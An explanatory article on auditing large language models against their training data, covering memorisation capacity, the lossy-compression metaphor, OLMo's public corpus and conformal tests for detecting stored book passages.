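# Checking whether a large AI model's outputs reflect its training data

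## What an audit compares, and with what

A large AI model is a program that generates text or images. It learns to do this from a very large collection of human work, called the corpus. A language model's corpus contains trillions of words, mostly from web pages. The finished model is far smaller than its corpus but can still reproduce a good deal of it, so people often call the model a compressed summary of its data. Whether that description is accurate matters to a novelist who suspects that a model has kept a copy of her book, and to a pollster who is thinking of questioning a model instead of the public. Both need an audit, which *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) defines as the systematic evaluation of a system, often against criteria set beforehand. Here, the audit compares a model's outputs with its training data.

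### From corpus to assistant

A language model takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next token. Most English tokens are whole words, but a word can also be split into several tokens. In their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. After their example phrase "So long and thanks for", a model with a vocabulary of only four words might give "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, the program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the phrase, and repeats.

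The probabilities come from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The training program moves through the corpus one token at a time. At each position it looks up the probability that the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The loss is minus the natural logarithm of that probability. If the next word is "all", the loss is 0.82; if it is "that", to which the model gave a low probability, the loss is 2.53. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it up, to reduce the average loss.

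This procedure pushes the model towards the proportions of the corpus. Suppose a phrase that occurs many times is followed by "he" in 70% of cases and by "she" in 30%. If the model gives "he" the probability p, its average loss on the phrase is −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. The loss there is 0.61, compared with 0.76 for a model that exaggerates the pattern and gives "he" a probability of 0.9. The statistician Cosma Shalizi makes the general point in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) that the fitting aims, by design, to reproduce the distribution of text in the corpus.

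Most phrases of more than a few words occur once or never in the corpus, so the model has no proportion to copy and has to use similar phrases instead. Shalizi calls this smoothing. It lets a model respond sensibly to a prompt that appears nowhere in its corpus, but it also contributes to the loss of detail, because treating two contexts as alike means ignoring their differences.

One more setting comes between the model and the reader. Before the program draws a token, it can sharpen or flatten the probabilities with a number called the temperature. Mathematically, it raises each probability to the power of one over the temperature and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin work this out for the four words:

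| Next word | Temperature 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| the | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| your | 0 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| that | 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.23 |

Someone who counts outputs sampled at temperature 0.5 will find "that" in 2% of them, although the model assigns it a probability of 8%. An auditor who doesn't record the temperature can mistake its effect for a property of the model.

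Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore add post-training, which Jurafsky and Martin divide into three stages. In instruction tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with good responses. In preference alignment, it trains on pairs of responses, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems. Shalizi notes in a footnote that learning from human feedback aims at a different distribution from that of the corpus. A mismatch between a chatbot and its pretraining data may therefore be what the developer wanted, so the base model is a fairer test of the idea that a model summarizes its training data, even though few people use one.

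### Where the picture of a summary comes from

The best-known version of the picture appeared in *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023), published in The New Yorker in February 2023. The essay begins with a German construction company whose Xerox copier altered a floor plan. The plan gave the areas of three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy gave all three as 14.13. To save space, the copier's software stored a single version of any patches that looked alike, and the three labels were similar enough to be stored as one. This kind of compression is lossy, meaning that it restores only an approximation of the original, while lossless compression restores the original exactly.

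Chiang suggested that ChatGPT is a lossy copy of the web and that its fabrications are compression artifacts. Like the wrong numbers in his photocopier example, they are readable, and a reader can detect them only by checking the originals. This is a large part of the case for auditing a model against its training data. Chiang also wrote that a user who looks for an exact sequence of words will never find it, because the model does not store the words themselves. Researchers can test this claim by trying to get the model to reproduce passages from its training data.

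Two years later, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) took up the image in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in the journal *Science*. They called large models "lossy JPEGs" of their corpora and compared them to market prices and government statistics, which are useful even though they discard most of the detail of what they summarise. Because training rewards a model for being right on average, they argued, it should be most accurate about situations that are common in the data and least accurate about rare or new ones.

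Farrell and Shalizi returned to the trade-off in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that the loss falls on small groups and on people who are thinly represented in the corpus, and that a model may give no sign when its output concerns them. *Blurry JPEG or Frozen Concentrate* (2023), an early reply, disputed the JPEG comparison and likened the process to removing water from orange juice, with randomness corresponding to the water. Whichever metaphor is better, the prediction about common and rare material is specific enough to be worth checking.

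### Passages, proportions and three references

The word "summary" covers two separate questions. The first is whether the model has stored a particular passage, and the second is whether the proportions of things in its outputs match those in the corpus. Researchers call the match in proportions distributional fidelity, and a model can have it without storing passages, or the reverse. A model might recite a software licence word for word because the corpus held thousands of copies, yet describe nearly every nurse as a woman when the corpus does so less often. Another might match the corpus's proportions on every topic without storing a complete sentence from it.

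A single passage reproduced by a model can be enough to show that the model has stored it, if the passage is too long and unusual to have been generated from general patterns in the language. To rule out that explanation, auditors use a matched control, which is a passage with the same kind of source, length and style that they know was not in the training data.

Proportions in a sample of outputs vary by chance, so Cen and Alur propose that auditors treat the problem as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, for example that women make up 30% of a model's outputs about some occupation, the same share as in the corpus. The auditor also decides in advance how often the test may reject this presumption when it is true, which is the false-positive rate. Suppose the auditor collects 20 outputs and 4 are about women. A model whose true share is 30% would give 4 or fewer about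 24% of the time, so the result is very weak evidence against the presumption. If 20 of 100 outputs are about women, the share is the same, but a model whose true share is 30% would give 20 or fewer less than 2% of the time.

The presumption in this example was about the corpus, but an output can also be compared with the human population or the facts. If most web pages credit an invention to the wrong person, a model that repeats the error is faithful to its corpus but wrong. A developer who corrects the error in post-training makes the model more truthful but less faithful to its corpus.

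The corpus is also not a representative sample of humanity. According to Jurafsky and Martin, people from the United States and other developed countries wrote a disproportionate share of it. Cleaning can skew it further, because the classifiers that developers use to remove toxic text often flag harmless writing in minority dialects such as African American English. A model that reproduced the remaining text perfectly would under-represent the people who write that way.

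### Splitting a gap into a data part and a model part

Some invented numbers show how the errors add up. Women hold 40% of the jobs in an occupation. They make up 30% of the mentions of that occupation in the corpus, and 20% of the people in the model's outputs about it. The outputs fall 20 points short of reality, and the shortfall splits in two:

20 − 40 = (30 − 40) + (20 − 30)

Of the 20 points, 10 were already missing from the corpus before training began, and the other 10 arose in the model. An auditor who has only the outputs and the employment statistics can see the total but cannot divide it between the corpus and the model, and may well blame the model for all of it. Better data would fix the part that came from the corpus, but might not change the part that arose in the model.

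The two parts can also cancel out. If post-training had raised women's share of outputs to 40%, a comparison with the workforce would show no gap, but the outputs would still differ from the corpus by 10 points.

The arithmetic is simple, but applying it correctly is harder. The split is half and half only in percentage points. The step from 40% to 30% is a fall of a quarter and the step from 30% to 20% is a fall of a third, so in relative terms the model accounts for more of the decline. Sampling temperature also affects the result. Suppose a model has learned the 30% exactly, and a single token determines whether it produces a man or a woman. Sampled at a temperature of about 0.61, it will produce women 20% of the time. The model's entire part of the gap would then come from a setting that the operator can easily change.

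The choice of corpus figure is the most troublesome of the three. Shalizi describes a prompt as a condition, meaning that the output is a draw from the text that tends to follow similar prompts. Suppose the auditor's prompt reads like the opening of a news report, and women make up 20% of the mentions in the model's outputs, 20% in news reports and 30% in the whole corpus. The model has then matched the relevant part of its data, and the 10-point gap that seemed to arise in the model comes from comparing it with the wrong documents. There is no neutral way to decide which documents resemble a prompt, so an audit that reports such a split ought to give the rule it used.

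### What each level of access allows

How much of this an auditor can do depends on what the developer shares. Most people can see only the model's text outputs, which the literature calls black-box access. With that, an auditor can prompt the model thousands of times, count the responses, and compare the counts with the population or the facts. A long enough recitation can show that a passage is stored in the model, but failing to get one is much weaker evidence that it isn't, since another prompt might have worked.

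Cen and Alur argue that auditors should have at least black-box access. It does not expose trade secrets, it works on any kind of model, and the evidence clearly comes from the system under test. Bucknall, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, want auditors to have more. The two positions are closer than the titles suggest, because Cen and Alur accept that black-box evidence sometimes needs supplementing. An audit against training data clearly needs more, because black-box access does not give auditors the training data to compare outputs with.

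An auditor with access to token probabilities can calculate a passage's generation probability, the chance that the model produces exactly that passage after a given prompt, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. In the textbook example, "all" has probability 0.44 and "the" has probability 0.77 after "all", so the model continues with "all the" about 34% of the time. A passage of 50 tokens at 0.9 each has a generation probability of roughly 0.005, so an auditor with text alone would need around 200 attempts to see it once. At 0.5 per token, the probability is below one in a thousand trillion, too low for sampling to find the passage in practice, but an auditor with token probabilities can still calculate it and compare it with that of a matched control.

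An auditor who has a model's weights can run it privately, set the temperature, inspect the internal activity that leads to an output, and train the model further to see what changes. But the published weights may not be for the version the auditor needs. The developers of Qwen 3 32B published the post-trained weights without the base model, so outsiders cannot examine the model as it was when training aimed to match the corpus.

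An auditor with both the weights and the corpus can look up a recited passage, count how often it occurs, measure the 30% in the example above instead of guessing it, and try to trace an output to particular documents. Splitting a gap requires only the corpus and a supply of outputs. The weights matter when the auditor wants to know why the model part arose, or to separate the effects of pretraining from those of later training.

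### OLMo, a model with a public corpus

Very few developers publish both a model and its training data. Models released this way are called open-data models, and many of the experiments on how outputs relate to training data use one family, OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe a version in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. They released the data for every training stage, along with intermediate copies of the model. Ai2's public announcement, also titled *Olmo 3* (2025), describes a December update that extended the reinforcement learning of one 32-billion-weight model by 21 days. Ai2 has since added Olmo Hybrid, a fully open model of a somewhat different design.

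Olmo 3 was pretrained on a mix of 5.9 trillion tokens, 76% of them from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from code. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks supply 0.04%. The team drew this mix from a pool of 9.3 trillion tokens with quite different proportions, in which code was only 1.5%. They trained many small models on different blends and picked proportions predicted to do well on tests, which favoured science and software. They also dropped low-quality web pages and repeated the best ones up to seven times. A model that produced code 7% of the time would match the mix but exceed the pool's share nearly fivefold, so an audit needs to define "the corpus" precisely before comparing a model with it.

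Ettinger and colleagues followed Olmo 3's pretraining with "midtraining" on 100 billion more tokens. By their own labels, about 57% of these tokens are synthetic, and other AI models wrote or rewrote much of that text. Some of the midtraining data consists of instructions and worked reasoning, meant to prepare the model for post-training. An auditor who treats the resulting base model as a summary of the human web will therefore be slightly wrong.

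The published mix is a reconstruction that includes every document that contributed at least one token to training, so finding a document in it does not prove that the model trained on the whole text. *SwaFlow* (2026), a later suite of language models with a different design trained on the same corpus, comes with the order of the data and 386 saved training states. With these, a researcher can regenerate the text behind any training step and compare the model before and after it.

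Olmo 3 is small by current standards. Jurafsky and Martin put the largest models at many trillions of weights. A result from OLMo can show that something happens in a real language model and how it depends on the data, but it may not happen to the same degree in a model a hundred times the size. The makers of closed models do not publish the details of their training, so outsiders mostly have to study the effect in those models without the corpus.

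## How much of the data a model can hold

A model's size limits how much it can store, so an outsider who knows the size can estimate the limit without seeing the training data. The estimate is in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Researchers can count the bits of information a language model stores because predicting text and compressing it are the same task.

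### From probabilities to file sizes

An efficient code gives short labels to likely messages and long labels to unlikely ones. The ideal label for a message with probability p is −log₂ p bits long, which is 3 bits for a probability of one in eight and 10 bits for one in 1,024. Arithmetic coding, a standard compression method, comes within two bits of the ideal however long the message is.

Suppose a sender and a receiver have the same model and the words "So long and thanks for", and the sender wants to transmit "all the fish". In Jurafsky and Martin's example, "all" has a probability of 0.44, and "the" has a probability of 0.77 after "all". We add "fish" to the vocabulary, with an invented probability of 0.5 after "all the". The sender divides the range from 0 to 1 among the possible next words, in a fixed order, giving each word an interval as wide as its probability.

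1. "All" comes first and gets the stretch from 0 to 0.44.
2. The sender divides this stretch in the same way for the second word. Other words take the first 23% of it, and "the" gets the rest, from 0.101 to 0.44.
3. "Fish" gets the lower half of that, from 0.101 to 0.271.

The last stretch is 0.169 wide, which is the probability of the three words together (0.44 × 0.77 × 0.5). Any number inside it identifies them. Binary fractions that begin 0.001 run from 0.125 to 0.25, so they all lie inside, and the sender can transmit just the digits 001. This message is 3 bits long, and the ideal length is 2.56 bits. The receiver runs the model, divides the numbers the same way, and at each step picks the word whose stretch contains the transmitted number.

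The training loss is the same quantity in other units. For "all" the loss was 0.82, and dividing by the natural logarithm of 2 gives 1.18 bits. Lowering the average loss on a corpus therefore shortens the file the model could compress it into, as Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) explain in *Language Modeling Is Compression*.

Llama 2, a model with 7 billion weights, reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to 8.9% of its original size when combined with an arithmetic coder, compared with 32.3% for the common program gzip. But decompressing the text also requires the model, which takes up another 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. With the weights included, the compressed version was 14 times as large as the original.

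Chinchilla, a large model trained mostly on text, compressed patches of photographs to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for the image format PNG. Chinchilla can hardly have stored those photographs, so compressing data well is not enough to show that a model has memorised it. The model may just be good at predicting that kind of material.

### Separating storage from general patterns

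Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) set out to separate the two explanations in *How much do language models memorize?* They divide what a model contains into information about its particular dataset, which they call unintended memorisation, and information about the process that generates such data, which they call generalisation. A reference model stands in for the process. The memorised bits of a passage x are the bits that the trained model saves compared with the reference:

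m(x) = max(0, log₂ p(x) − log₂ q(x))

Here p(x) is the probability the trained model assigns to the passage, and q(x) is the probability the reference assigns to it. If the reference needs 200 bits to encode a paragraph and the trained model needs 150, the trained model has memorised 50 bits of it. If the trained model needs 210, the count of memorised bits is zero.

With real text, the measured amount of memorisation depends on the reference model. If the reference model predicts ordinary grammar poorly, the formula counts some of the trained model's knowledge of grammar as memorisation. If the reference model has also memorised the paragraph, the formula misses the trained model's memorisation of it.

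To measure capacity, Morris and colleagues avoided this problem by training models on random strings of tokens. Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the procedure in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, drawing each token from 2,048 equally likely ones. Each token therefore carries 11 bits, and a string of 64 tokens carries 704. Because there is no grammar to learn and no string helps to predict another, a model that can encode a string in fewer than 704 bits must have stored something about that string. As a check, Tan and colleagues also scored 1,024 random strings that were not in the training data, and their models saved less than a quarter of a bit on each.

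As the set of strings grows, the total number of bits the model stores rises and then levels off. Morris and colleagues took this plateau as the model's capacity, which was about 3.6 bits per parameter, or weight. The figure was 3.51 when each weight took up 16 bits of memory and 3.83 when it took up 32, so doubling the memory increased capacity by only 9%.

A pattern in ordinary text can help a model predict thousands of passages, whereas a stored string helps with only one. *How much can language models memorize?*, in the version published in 2026, reports that models memorise until their capacity is full, and that unintended memorisation then falls as they begin to generalise. Because the fixed capacity also has to cover more passages as corpora grow, the researchers predict that tests of whether a document was in the corpus will weaken.

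A model can learn a general rule without first filling its memory, though. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small models on modular division. In modular arithmetic, numbers start again from zero when they reach a fixed value, as hours do on a clock, and dividing a by b means finding the number that gives a when multiplied by b. Some models learned the rule straight away, although their estimated capacity was more than enough to memorise every example.

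### Eight billion weights and fifteen trillion tokens

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Morris and colleagues compare a model of this size with a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, which they put at about 7 terabytes. On those figures, the model could hold about 0.05% of its corpus.

However, 7 terabytes is less than half a byte per token. Delétang and colleagues count four bytes per token for the pretrained models they tested. At that rate, the corpus would be 60 terabytes and the share would be 0.006%.

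Neither comparison is quite fair, because the capacity figure comes from random strings, which can't be compressed, while 60 terabytes of ordinary text contains a lot of repetition and predictable wording. If the corpus compressed as well as Wikipedia did with Llama 2, it would shrink to a little over 5 terabytes, and the model could hold about 0.07% of that, close to the share implied by Morris and colleagues' figure. By any of these counts, the model has room for about one bit per 520 tokens, or roughly one yes-or-no answer per page of text.

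Applying the 3.6 figure to the 8-billion-parameter example is also an extrapolation. The researchers measured capacity on models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, so the example is 400 times as large as the largest of these. The study also included models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the researchers used models of that size only to check their predictions about membership tests.

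Studies using other kinds of data have found different capacities. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) used invented biographies and found a capacity of 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. They estimated that a 7-billion-parameter model could hold more knowledge than English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) used random facts in the form "Paris, capital of, France" and searched for the smallest model that could learn them all.

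| Study | What the model stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings, training all weights | 3.95 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random strings | 3.51 to 3.83 |
| Tan and colleagues | Random strings, training only a small add-on (an adapter) | 2.0 to 3.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues | Random facts, in sets of 1,560 or more | 2.04 to 2.19 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 1,000 repetitions | 2 |
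| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies, 100 repetitions | 1 |
| Song and Ye | Random answers to short questions | 0.785 |

The estimates differ partly because the researchers counted different things. In the experiments with facts and short questions, they gave the model the question, so they counted only the bits in the answer. Basareh and colleagues also required a perfect score, while the random-string method counts partial storage.

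Training time also matters. Tan and colleagues measured 3.04 after a sixteenth of the training and 3.95 at the end, when the figure was still rising slowly. A model trained on a real corpus sees each text far fewer times than the models in these experiments did. Olmo 3's developers repeated even their best web pages no more than seven times, so a model trained that way probably stores much less than it could.

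Basareh and colleagues argue that earlier studies underestimated how much models can hold because the training was tuned too little. In their own runs, the smallest successful model's width (the length of the list of numbers that represents each token) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But each new person or place in their data also needed its own entry in the model's token table. In the largest test, with 49,920 facts, the table made up 99% of the parameters. When they included the table in the parameter count, capacity levelled off at about 2 bits per parameter.

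Operators often round a model's weights to save memory. According to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding to 8 bits per weight barely reduced capacity, but rounding to 4 bits reduced it to about 0.7 bits per parameter. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, kept most of their capacity. With 32 experts, it fell by a factor of 1.3, although only 8.8% of the parameters were active at a time.

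These disagreements matter less for an audit than they might seem to, because every estimate in the table implies that a model loses most of the detail in its training data. An 8-billion-parameter model would hold roughly 0.8 to 4 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the corpus's compressed size.

### Lossy compression and the information bottleneck

A lossy compressor is useful if it discards the right things. An MP3 file, for instance, leaves out frequencies that people cannot hear. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning Is Forgetting* that language models similarly keep the information that helps with prediction and drop the rest.

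Their argument uses the information bottleneck, a theory that Naftali Tishby and colleagues proposed in 2000. Call the text that a model has received so far X, the text that follows Y, and the model's internal activity in between Z. This activity consists of long lists of numbers from which the model computes its prediction. The mutual information I(X;Z) measures how much the activity reveals about the preceding text, and I(Y;Z) how much it reveals about what comes next. The best activity is whatever makes this quantity as small as possible:

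I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

The number β sets how much weight predictive information gets. When β is close to zero, the best activity is the same for every text, so it preserves nothing. When β is very large, the best activity keeps everything that helps to predict the next words.

Conklin and colleagues call the ratio I(Y;Z) / I(X;Z) optimality. If the activity (Z) carries 4 units of information about the preceding text (X) and 3 about the following text (Y), the ratio is 0.75. A ratio of 1 means that all the information kept about the preceding text is relevant to the following text. Keeping a detail that makes no difference to what follows, such as which of two interchangeable words a writer chose, adds to the 4 but not to the 3, so the ratio falls.

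They tracked this ratio through the training of OLMo 2, the predecessor of Olmo 3, using 10,000 samples of web text. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the information about the following text rose first. Then, at about the time the loss began to level off, the information about the preceding text began to fall slowly, and the ratio moved towards 1. The 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase, but then fluctuated and moved slowly away from the optimum.

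Across 47 open-weight models, those with higher optimality tended to do better on six standard tests (correlation 0.52). The amount of information about the following text did not predict scores by itself (0.08). Scores correlated more strongly with how clearly a model's activity distinguished responses that people preferred from ones they rejected (0.76). The finished models differ in many ways, so these correlations don't show that compression caused the better scores.

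The measurement also does not directly test the claim that training compresses the corpus, because it covers a model's activity while it processes a text, and memorised passages are stored in the weights. A model reciting a software licence needs only enough activity to track its place in the text, so it could score well on optimality and still have memorised the licence word for word.

Researchers disputed the theory before anyone applied it to large language models. In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported the same two phases in small networks, and argued that the second phase helps networks handle new examples. Andrew Saxe and colleagues replied that the compression came from tanh, the function the networks applied to their internal values. Tanh squeezes large values together near 1 or −1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had measured information by sorting values into bins, so when tanh squeezed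 different values into the same bin, information seemed to be lost. With ReLU, a function that leaves positive values as they are, the compression phase disappeared.

*Information Bottleneck* (2021) quotes one response, that the critics "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) supports the critics and attributes the compression phase to activation functions that squeeze their outputs, such as tanh. But *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) lists several studies that also found compression with ReLU, though not always, and depending on the network's starting weights. The review *To Compress or Not to Compress* (2023) describes the evidence as inconsistent and cites work showing that one simple class of networks can generalise without compressing.

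Conklin and colleagues' results renew support for the theory in much larger models, but their estimator is a softened version of the same binning. They accept that it does not measure the true amount of information in a model, and use it to compare models on the same sample of text. This use is reasonable, but it does not settle the old argument about absolute amounts of compression.

### Which details survive

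A novelist who suspects that a model has stored her book needs a test for that particular book, because the model's total capacity doesn't show which texts it contains. A 100,000-word novel takes up about 600 kilobytes. In Delétang and colleagues' tests, the compression program LZMA2 reduced Wikipedia to 23% of its size, and at that rate the novel would take up 138 kilobytes. A model with a capacity of 3.6 gigabytes would have room for about 26,000 such novels if it stored nothing else. Even a model that stored less than 0.1% of its training data could contain her book.

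A model is more likely to store data that is repeated. Tan and colleagues planted random eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits of information, among the examples used to train an adapter for a small language model. After three passes through the data, the adapter had stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once, 18.9 bits of one that appeared four times, and 23.8 bits of one that appeared 16 times. When they used reinforcement learning instead, the adapter stored none of the numbers, because the model never produced the right one by chance and so never received a reward for it.

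In Morris and colleagues' experiments with real text, models memorised passages with rare words the most. This partly follows from the formula, because a reference model needs many bits to encode a rare word, and a model that has stored the word can save nearly all of them.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 93 open-weight models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, up to 1,400 factual questions of increasing obscurity. Larger models answered more of the obscure questions, and accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of model size. Newer models did not hold measurably more facts for their size than older ones, though they are much more efficient at other tasks.

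A model short of space might be expected to keep a consistent rule and drop a set of unrelated errors, because the rule takes much less space to store. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, using mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only copied these frequencies would give the correct solution the same probability as all the possible wrong ones combined.

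When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solution 59% of the time. When all the errors followed one false rule, the share was 48.8%, essentially no preference. Both results fit the idea that the model favours answers that compress well. Krestnikov then made a false rule progressively longer to describe, from one stored number to 64, which should have pushed the model further towards the correct solution. Instead, the share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. Krestnikov now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments, not as a mechanism they measured.

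## Finding passages the model has stored

To find out whether a model has stored a particular book, an auditor can prompt it with the beginning of a passage and calculate the generation probability of the rest. For a prompt p and a continuation made up of the tokens y₁ to yₙ, this is the product of the token probabilities:

P(y | p) = P(y₁ | p) × P(y₂ | p, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | p, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The auditor gets these factors by running the real passage through the model once and recording the probability of each token. Researchers usually prompt with 50 tokens and measure the probability of the next 50. At that length, even a 0.1% chance of generating the whole continuation requires a typical token probability of 87%. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports a generation probability of about 35% for a passage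 from *The Great Gatsby* in Llama 1 30B, an early Meta model. Anyone who entered the first part of the passage would get the rest word for word about once in every three attempts.

### Storing a passage and reproducing it

Memorisation means that a model's weights encode a training passage, while extraction means getting the model to output it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on the subject, combines the two by defining memorisation as the ability to reproduce training passages in response to a suitable prompt, so a passage in the weights counts only if some prompt makes the model produce it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues separate the terms in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (2026) because a model can encode a passage without reliably reproducing it.

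A model can produce a long passage from a book without having memorised it, because the text may be in the prompt or so predictable that any good model would produce it. Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *The Files Are in the Computer* that such a passage must be encoded in the model's parameters, because "there is nowhere else it could be", but this inference fails in both cases.

In a deliberately extreme test, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues asked the chatbot version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from elsewhere. It repeated both sets equally well, so its success with the training passages was not evidence of memorisation.

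Cooper and colleagues also tried a more serious method, in which a program searches for a prompt that makes the model produce a target sentence. If the prompt is shorter than the sentence, the sentence counts as memorised. The method's inventors found such a prompt for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Cooper and colleagues did the same with Llama 2 13B. They then found a shorter prompt for a remark of similar length that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model's training had ended. Llama 2 may well have memorised the Gretzky line, but this method can't establish that it did.

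Ideally, an auditor would compare models that trained on a passage with otherwise identical models that did not. The difference is called counterfactual memorisation:

memorisation of x = (average score on x of models trained with x) − (average score on x of models trained without x)

The score can be the generation probability. If it averages 30% for models trained on a passage and 2% for models that were not, the counterfactual memorisation is 28 percentage points. A stock phrase would score highly in both groups, so the difference would be close to zero.

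The definition is clear, but applying it is very expensive. Training involves chance, so each average needs several models, each trained separately. The models in the second group must also train without any near copy of the passage, or they could learn it from a quotation on another web page. For a large commercial model, only the developer could attempt this, and even they could not afford to do it for many passages.

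### Comparing with passages the model never saw

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues propose a much cheaper comparison, which needs only one model. Instead of scoring the same passage on different models, the auditor scores different passages on the same model. Statisticians call the procedure a conformal test:

1. Choose the candidates, meaning the passages to test. They might come from Wikipedia entries that existed before the model's training ended.
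2. Collect matched controls in the same way, for example passages of the same length from newer Wikipedia entries. The corpus must not contain them or any near copy of them.
3. Before looking at any scores, fix the prompts, the sampling settings, the scoring method and an acceptable false-positive rate.
4. Score the controls and the candidate.
5. Count the controls that score at least as high as the candidate, add one, and divide by the number of controls plus one. The result is the conformal p-value.
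6. Claim that the model has memorised the candidate only if the p-value is no higher than the chosen false-positive rate.

Suppose an auditor has 19 controls and accepts a false-positive rate of 5%. The model gives the highest-scoring control a generation probability of 2 in a million and the next one 4 in a billion. The other 17 score lower still. The auditor then tests three candidates:

| Candidate | Generation probability | Controls scoring at least as high | Conformal p-value | Claim of memorisation? |
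|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 in a thousand | 0 | 1/20 = 0.05 | Yes |
| B | 5 in 100 million | 1 | 2/20 = 0.10 | No |
| C | 1 in a trillion | 12 | 13/20 = 0.65 | No |

With these numbers, the threshold is the highest control score, 2 in a million. Candidate B scores higher than 18 of the 19 controls but does not exceed the threshold.

The 5% comes from ranking. If A were another unseen passage like the 19 controls, all 20 would be equally likely to score highest, so A would come top one time in 20. This is true however widely the scores are spread, which is useful because generation probabilities vary by many orders of magnitude.

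With 19 controls, an auditor cannot test at a false-positive rate below 5%. A rate of 1% requires at least 99 controls, and 0.1% requires 999. The rate applies to each candidate passage separately, so an auditor who tests 1,000 unseen passages at 5% should expect about 50 false positives.

The test works without a special rule for requests to repeat a text. For these requests, the controls score as high as the candidates, which raises the threshold, so no candidate passes.

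However, the comparison is reliable only if the controls are the same kind of text as the candidates. If the candidates are software licences and the controls are poems, the licences will score higher because they are more predictable, and the auditor will wrongly report them as memorised. Including a control that was in the corpus after all is less harmful. It can only raise the threshold, so the auditor misses some memorised passages but does not make false claims.

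Sometimes an auditor can't find closely matched text to use as a control. For example, there are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so an auditor testing the existing ones has to compare them with mysteries by other writers. Cooper and colleagues accept such comparisons as long as the auditor reports the controls used.

### Ten tokens and fifty tokens

OLMo 2's training corpus is public, so Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues could try their test on passages they knew to be inside or outside it. They took 5,000 candidates from Wikipedia entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, all of them in the corpus, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. They gave the 32-billion-parameter base model the first 50 tokens of each passage and had it continue using greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step.

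In a test of the next 10 tokens, the model reproduced the ending of 377 training passages (7.54%). The same procedure also flagged 1.84% of passages the model had never seen, because ten tokens may be just the end of a date or a stock phrase, which a model can often guess. This false-positive floor is about 24% of the apparent extraction rate. A researcher who tested only training passages would have missed it and put all 377 matches down to memorisation.

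With 50-token endings, the model reproduced far fewer training passages (0.74%), but it also reproduced almost no control passages (0.04%). The only control it reproduced turned out to overlap with the training data.

Greedy decoding gives only a yes or a no for each passage. The researchers therefore ran the test again with generation probabilities, which also register passages that the model nearly reproduced. This time the longer endings revealed more memorisation:

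| Result | 10-token endings | 50-token endings |
|---|---|---|
| Training passages reproduced under greedy decoding | 7.54% | 0.74% |
| False-positive floor under greedy decoding | 1.84% | 0.04% |
| Training passages above the probability threshold, minus false positives, at a false-positive rate of about 0.1% | 1.06% | 2.64% |

The ranking reverses because the controls often scored highly on short endings. A 10-token ending needed a generation probability of 0.95 to count as memorised, while a 50-token ending needed only about 9 in a million. Many published studies report short matches without controls, so their figures probably include many endings that the model predicted without having memorised them.

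### Thresholds for a whole book

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues tested individual books by comparing each one with a newer book by the same author. The older books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that Meta used to train its Llama models. The newer ones came out after the cutoff for Llama 3.1's training data. The control for *The Hunger Games*, for example, was its prequel *Sunrise on the Reaping*.

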